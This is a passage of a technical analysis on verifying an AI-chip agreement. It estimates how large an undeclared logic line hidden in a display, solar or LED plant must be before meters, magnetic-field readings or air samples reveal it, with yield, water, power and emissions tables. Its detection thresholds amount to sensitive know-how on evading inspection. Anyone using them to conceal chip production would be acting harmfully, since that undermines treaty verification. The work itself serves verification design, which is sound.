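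If the solar plant still draws 8 megawatts when idle, a logic line using 3 to 6 megawatts would raise its draw by 38 to 75%. If an idle display plant draws a third of its normal load, the same line would add only 3 to 8%. In either case, the operator could blame the extra power on clean-room fans or water treatment, so inspectors would want records from several earlier stoppages.

Power quality distinguishes the plants less well. A voltage dip of a fraction of a second can stop a chipmaking machine and ruin the wafers inside, so under the industry standard SEMI F47, these machines should keep working when the voltage falls to half its normal level for a fifth of a second. A fab may ask the utility for two separate supply lines, or install flywheels and batteries to cover short dips. Display makers may do the same, since a dip can spoil many large sheets at once. Such a request would be a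 little more surprising from a solar cell plant.

Backup generators are better for telling a fab from a data centre than from a display plant. Epoch AI reports that a data centre's generators can often supply its full peak load, though this is becoming less true of the largest sites. Fabs typically back up safety systems, exhaust fans and some critical tools, and let the rest stop. With 2.5-megawatt generators, a 119-megawatt data centre would need about 48 to cover its full load, while a fab with the same load that backed up 20 to 30% of it would need about 10 to 14. A display plant could have as many as the fab.

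Hourly records for a single plant would usually have to come from its utility, because published figures tend to cover a whole region. On a grid carrying 10,000 megawatts, a line drawing 5 megawatts would account for 0.05% of the total.

An observer allowed to stand near the plant's power line could roughly estimate the plant's load without the utility's help. The current in an overhead line creates a magnetic field that alternates 50 or 60 times a second. A 138-kilovolt line delivering 100 megawatts carries about 420 amperes. If its three wires are side by side, 5 metres apart and 15 metres up, the field on the ground is about 3 microtesla. Another 5 megawatts would raise it by about 0.15 microtesla, which a sensitive magnetometer can easily measure. The observer could log the load every minute, after correcting for changes in the wires' height. The method fails if the cables run underground,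 and a large generator or battery inside the plant could hide part of the load.

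## A small logic line inside a larger plant: a worked test

The size of an undeclared logic line largely determines whether a meter or an air sample would reveal it. An agreement on AI chips needs to catch lines large enough to matter, so the calculation starts with the number of chips on a wafer.

### How many AI processors a small line could make

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, measures about 814 square millimetres, and a 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 60 of them. A line starting 1,000 wafers a month would make about 720,000 a year before losses.

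Defects spoil many of these. Epoch AI gives typical yields of 50–85% for advanced processes, with lower yields for larger chips. Engineers often estimate yield with Murphy's formula:

Y = ((1 − e^(−A × D)) ÷ (A × D))²

where A is the chip's area and D the number of defects per unit of area. Tom's Hardware's *Spitballing Nvidia's RTX 5090 GPU die manufacturing costs* applies it to a graphics processor of 7.5 square centimetres, assuming 0.05 defects per square centimetre on a mature TSMC process. Of the 68 complete chips on each wafer, 47 have no defects, a yield of 69%.

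Packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, loses a few per cent more. With a 69% yield and a 3% packaging loss, each wafer gives about 40 working processors. The ranges in the table use Epoch AI's full range of yields and packaging losses of 1–5%. The third column compares each line with the wafers used for chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Epoch AI estimates that these chips took about 29,000 of TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre wafers a month in 2025.

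| Wafer starts a month | Working processors a year | Share of the four companies' wafer use | Time to make two million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 480,000 (340,000–610,000) | 3.5% | 4 years |
| 5,000 | 2.4 million (1.7–3.0 million) | 17% | 10 months |
| 20,000 | 9.6 million (6.8–12 million) | 70% | 2.5 months |

Two million is a useful yardstick because IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) equates the computing power of two million H200s, which use the same size of processor, with that of one lab the size of OpenAI.

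Even the smallest line could, in about 16 months, match the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives as its median estimate of chips smuggled to China through 2025. It could also undo much of a successful chip count. *Introducing Plan A*, which describes a proposed deal between the United States and China, cites an estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, the count would miss 300,000, and the line would make that many in under eight months.

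The largest line in the table would be on the scale of a national programme. For comparison, SemiAnalysis expects Huawei's Ascend AI chips to need at most 20,000 wafers a month from SMIC.

These figures assume an experienced manufacturer. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the yield of an H100-sized chip would fall to 24%, and the smallest line would make about 170,000 processors a year. The operator would also need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which Epoch AI considers the likely bottlenecks for AI chips in 2024 and 2025. A fixed number of chips matters less as the world's stock grows. Epoch AI estimates that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, though an agreement that limited production would slow that growth.

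An older process would need a much larger line for the same computing power. Google's first TPU, a 28-nanometre AI chip from 2015, performed roughly a ninth as many 8-bit operations per square millimetre as an H100. On that basis, it would take about 9,000 wafers at 28 nanometres to match 1,000 leading-edge wafers. If each older wafer has 45 masked layers instead of 70, the older line would use nearly six times as much water and electricity at TSMC's average rates per layer. It would not need EUV machines, but its metered water and electricity use would make it far easier to find.

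### Scaling Arizona's water and power

The forecast for TSMC's first Arizona fab implies about 27 cubic metres of water and 4,300 kilowatt-hours of electricity per wafer. The table applies these rates to the three lines and compares the results with the host plants' use. For the display plant, it uses the 26,500 cubic metres of water a day approved for the whole Wisconsin site and its neighbours, because the city's meter would record that total.

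| | 1,000 wafers a month | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water per day | 900 m³ | 4,500 m³ | 18,000 m³ |
| Average electrical load | 6 MW | 30 MW | 119 MW |
| Added to Wisconsin water supply | 3.4% | 17% | 68% |
| Added to display plant's power (220–315 MW) | 2–3% | 10–14% | 38–54% |
| Added to solar plant's water (6,400 m³ a day) | 14% | 70% | 280% |
| Added to solar plant's power (33 MW) | 18% | 91% | 360% |
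| Added to LED plant's water (1,050–3,900 m³ a day) | 23–86% | 115–430% | 460–1,700% |
| Added to LED plant's power (23 MW) | 27% | 130% | 530% |

The solar plant is the one planned for Zhangjiagang, and the LED plant is the hypothetical one making 100,000 wafers a month. None of the hosts could absorb the 20,000-wafer line. The 5,000-wafer line would nearly double the solar plant's power use, so a large display plant is the only plausible host for it.

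Small lines are probably less efficient than these figures suggest, because the operator needs at least one of every machine. On the assumptions used for Arizona, a line starting 1,000 wafers a month would need about a third of one EUV machine's capacity. The machine would still draw about 1.2 megawatts for most of the day, so EUV power use per wafer would be nearly three times that in the 20,000-wafer fab. If the whole line used 50% more water and power per wafer, it would need 1,350 cubic metres of water a day and 9 megawatts of power.

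Other assumptions give lower figures. At TSMC's company-wide rates, the smallest line would need about 370 cubic metres of water a day and 3.3 megawatts. Even at Arizona's rates, it would take about 220 cubic metres of city water a day, less than 1% of the Wisconsin supply, if it recycled as much as NIST expects of the Phoenix site once the new reclamation plant opens. Recycling doesn't reduce the electrical load, so the line is more likely to show up in power readings than in water readings.

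### Detecting a 3.4% increase

Suppose an observer reads the Wisconsin water meter every month and knows the plant's normal use exactly. Use varies at random by 5%, meaning that one standard deviation is 5% of the average. An increase of 3.4% would be impossible to recognise in a single month. Averaging n months divides the random variation by √n, so the increase reaches k standard deviations after

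n = (k × 5% ÷ 3.4%)²

months. For two standard deviations, n is 8.7, so the observer needs about nine months of readings. At TSMC's company-wide rate of water use, the increase would be only 1.4%, and reaching the same level would take more than four years.

Nine months is also optimistic because it gives only an even chance of an alarm. Random variation is as likely to push the average below the alarm level as above it. Raising the chance to 84% takes 20 months. At full production, the line would have made about 360,000 processors after nine months and 800,000 after 20. The observer might gain some time because a new fab draws water and power while it is still qualifying its process.

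An alarm set at two standard deviations also goes off at about 2.3% of innocent plants. If inspectors watched 1,000 innocent plants, they would get about 23 false alarms, more than the draft treaty's yearly limit of 20 challenge inspections. Setting the alarm at three standard deviations would cut that to about one, but inspectors would need 35 months to have an 84% chance of finding the line.

In practice the observer must also estimate normal use from earlier readings, which vary too. With 12 months of earlier readings, the observer needs 31 months instead of nine for an even chance of an alarm. With eight months or fewer, the baseline is too uncertain for any number of later readings to be enough. If the line was already running when the readings began, there would be no increase to find. The observer would then have to compare the plant with similar plants, which may differ by much more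 than 3.4%.

The formula also treats each month as independent. If half of each month's deviation carries over into the next, perhaps because of a long hot spell or a slow change in product mix, the observer needs three times as many readings.

### What verified production figures would add

More readings can't correct a constant error. An observer would normally predict a plant's water use from its declared output. If water use is proportional to output and the declared output is 3.4% too high, the prediction will be too, and the excess will exactly equal the water used by the hidden line. The difference between predicted and actual use would average zero however long the readings continued.

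Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty at plants that handle large amounts of plutonium. If a plant separates 8 tonnes a year and its measurements are off by 1%, inspectors can't rule out a loss of 80 kg, ten times what the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Baker describes how the agency therefore uses surveillance and checks the plant's layout, as well as checking its declared accounts.

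Verified production figures would reduce both the constant error and the monthly variation. Suppose changes in output cause 4.6% of the variation and everything else causes 2%. These combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives the original 5%. If inspectors know the true output, only the 2% remains.

| What the observer knows | Monthly variation | Even chance of an alarm | 84% chance of an alarm |
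|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use, exactly | 5% | 9 months | 20 months |
| Normal use, estimated from 24 earlier months | 5% | 14 months | 103 months |
| Normal use, estimated from 12 earlier months | 5% | 31 months | Never |
| Declared output that is 3.4% too high | 5% | Never | Never |
| Output verified to within 0.5%, and normal use per sheet | 2% | 2 months | 5 months |

Existing proposals cover much of what this would take. Scher and Thiergart propose checking that chip fabs have the capacity they claim, using inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits, and expect this to be feasible within a year. Wasil and colleagues propose inspections to establish how many chips a fab makes and of what kind, with continuous monitoring as an option. Both proposals concern declared chip fabs, so a treaty would have to extend the checks to display, solar and LED plants.

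Display output should be easier to verify than chip output. A plant making 90,000 large panels a month receives about 3,000 sheets of glass a day, each the size of a small room. Baker lists continuous monitoring of a site's gates as a method used in nuclear arms control, and cameras could similarly monitor the entrance where the glass arrives. An audit of the stores might also find the logic line's wafers. Wafers usually travel in boxes of 25, so the smallest line would need about 40 boxes a month.

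Verified figures would also let inspectors compare several inputs. Extra display production would need more glass, water and electricity in fairly fixed proportions, whereas a logic line would need more water and electricity but no extra glass.

### The smallest line that would show in each plant

The next table assumes 12 months of readings, a monthly variation of 5%, an alarm at two standard deviations and a possible constant error of 5%. The line must then increase a plant's use by at least

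5% + (2 × 5% ÷ √12) = 7.9%

for an even chance of detection if the constant error works against the observer. The ranges cover both Arizona's rates and TSMC's lower company-wide rates, along with the uncertainty in each host's own use.

| Host plant | Smallest line by water, wafers a month | Smallest line by power, wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Display | 2,300–5,700 | 2,900–7,600 |
| Solar | 560–1,400 | 440–790 |
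| LED | 90–840 | 300–540 |

A display plant could therefore hide a line that makes more than a million AI processors a year. The results for solar and LED plants are more encouraging, but they depend on the 5% assumption. If price swings made a solar plant's monthly use vary by 20% and nobody could verify its output, the smallest visible line would rise to roughly 1,200–2,900 wafers a month based on water use and 900–1,700 based on power use.

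Much smaller discrepancies in a plant's records can also hide a line. The two silane totals for the Zhangjiagang plant differ by 22% of the larger total. If its water and power records were equally inconsistent, the discrepancies could hide all the water and power the smallest line uses.

### Which gases would stand out

A line starting 1,000 wafers a month would be 3.8% the size of GlobalFoundries' Fab 8, so the table lists 3.8% of Fab 8's reported releases. A leading-edge line would probably release more per wafer.

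| Substance | Line's yearly release | In an LCD plant | In a TOPCon solar plant | In a blue LED plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2O | 2,200 kg | Clear in purchases | About 15% of what the plant may release | Possible, since LED makers also use it |
| CF4 | 350 kg | Perhaps 2% of the plant's own, or more | Clear | Clear |
| Heat-transfer fluids | 180 kg | Clear only if the plant uses different fluids | Clear | Possible |
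| NF3 | 13 kg | 0.5% of the plant's own | Clear | Clear |
| CHF3 | 3 kg | Possible | Clear if measured | Possible |
| CH3F | 0.8 kg | Clear if measured | Clear if measured | Clear if measured |
| SF6 | 0.2 kg | 0.01% of the plant's own | Lost among substation leaks | Lost among the plant's own |

The line's use of N2O would be clear only in purchase records. A kilometre downwind, its emissions would add about 1.4 parts per billion to a background of roughly 340, and soil and traffic could easily cause a similar difference.

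A small logic line hardly changes the ratio of NF3 to SF6. The smallest line would raise the Wisconsin design's ratio of 1.2 by 0.5%. Raising it to 1.5 would take another 650 kg of NF3, which would require a logic line of about 50,000 wafers a month, twice the size of Fab 8.

NF3 purchases are slightly more useful. The smallest line's 6.6 tonnes a year would be 2–7% of the estimate for the display plant. Detecting that increase would take as long as detecting the extra water.

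For a gas that the host doesn't release, the smallest visible line is simply

1,000 wafers a month × (smallest detectable increase ÷ increase caused by the 1,000-wafer line).

The next table uses the concentrations that the plume formula gives one kilometre downwind in cloudy weather. The detectable increases are assumptions about what a good laboratory could distinguish from the air upwind.

| Substance | Added by 1,000 wafers a month | Assumed detectable increase | Smallest visible line, wafers a month |
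|---|---|---|---|
| CF4, at a solar or LED plant | 110 parts per trillion | 10 | 90 |
| NF3, at a solar or LED plant | 5 | 1 | 200 |
| FC-3283, where the host uses none | 4 | 1 | 250 |
| CH3F, where the host uses none | 0.6 | 0.5 | 800 |

### Would the chemistry still show?

The case for chemical testing is strongest at a solar plant, where CF4 could reveal a line of 90 wafers a month but meters could detect only lines of at least several hundred. At a display plant, the advantage depends on CH3F and the heat-transfer fluids. If the plant uses neither CH3F nor FC-3283, air samples could reveal a line much smaller than the 2,300 wafers a month that the water test requires. But display makers may well use similar fluids, and the exhaust contains so little CH3F that a modest drop in emissions would make the smallest line undetectable.

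These limits are also less certain than the meter results. Fab 8's gas figures come largely from EPA's default factors. If the hidden line released a tenth as much CF4 per wafer as those figures suggest, the smallest detectable line at a solar plant would rise from 90 to 900 wafers a month. Wastewater samples could provide other markers, such as cobalt, but only where the plant discharges enough water to sample before other sewage dilutes it.

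Even a clear detection might have an innocent explanation. GlobalFoundries reports that research and development causes less than 5% of Fab 8's greenhouse-gas emissions. A research laboratory at a display company could therefore release as much as the smallest line, so inspectors would need to know which laboratories the host had declared.

Combining a meter test with a chemical marker would make each visit more likely to find a hidden line. Suppose one host plant in 1,000 has such a line, and the meter test detects 84% of them but gives false alarms at 2.3% of plants without one. As in the wastewater example, each marker has a 70% chance of revealing the line and also appears at 10% of plants without one.

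| Evidence at a plant | Innocent plants flagged per 1,000 | Chance that a flagged plant has a hidden line |
|---|---|---|
| Marker only | 100 | 0.7% |
| Meter only | 23 | 3.5% |
| Meter and one marker | 2.3 | 20% |
| Meter and two markers | 0.2 | 64% |

With the meter and one marker, inspectors could visit every flagged plant and still have most of their 20 visits left. The calculation assumes that innocent causes of one signal don't also cause the other. Converting a display line from LCD to OLED production would break that assumption, because it could set off both signals.
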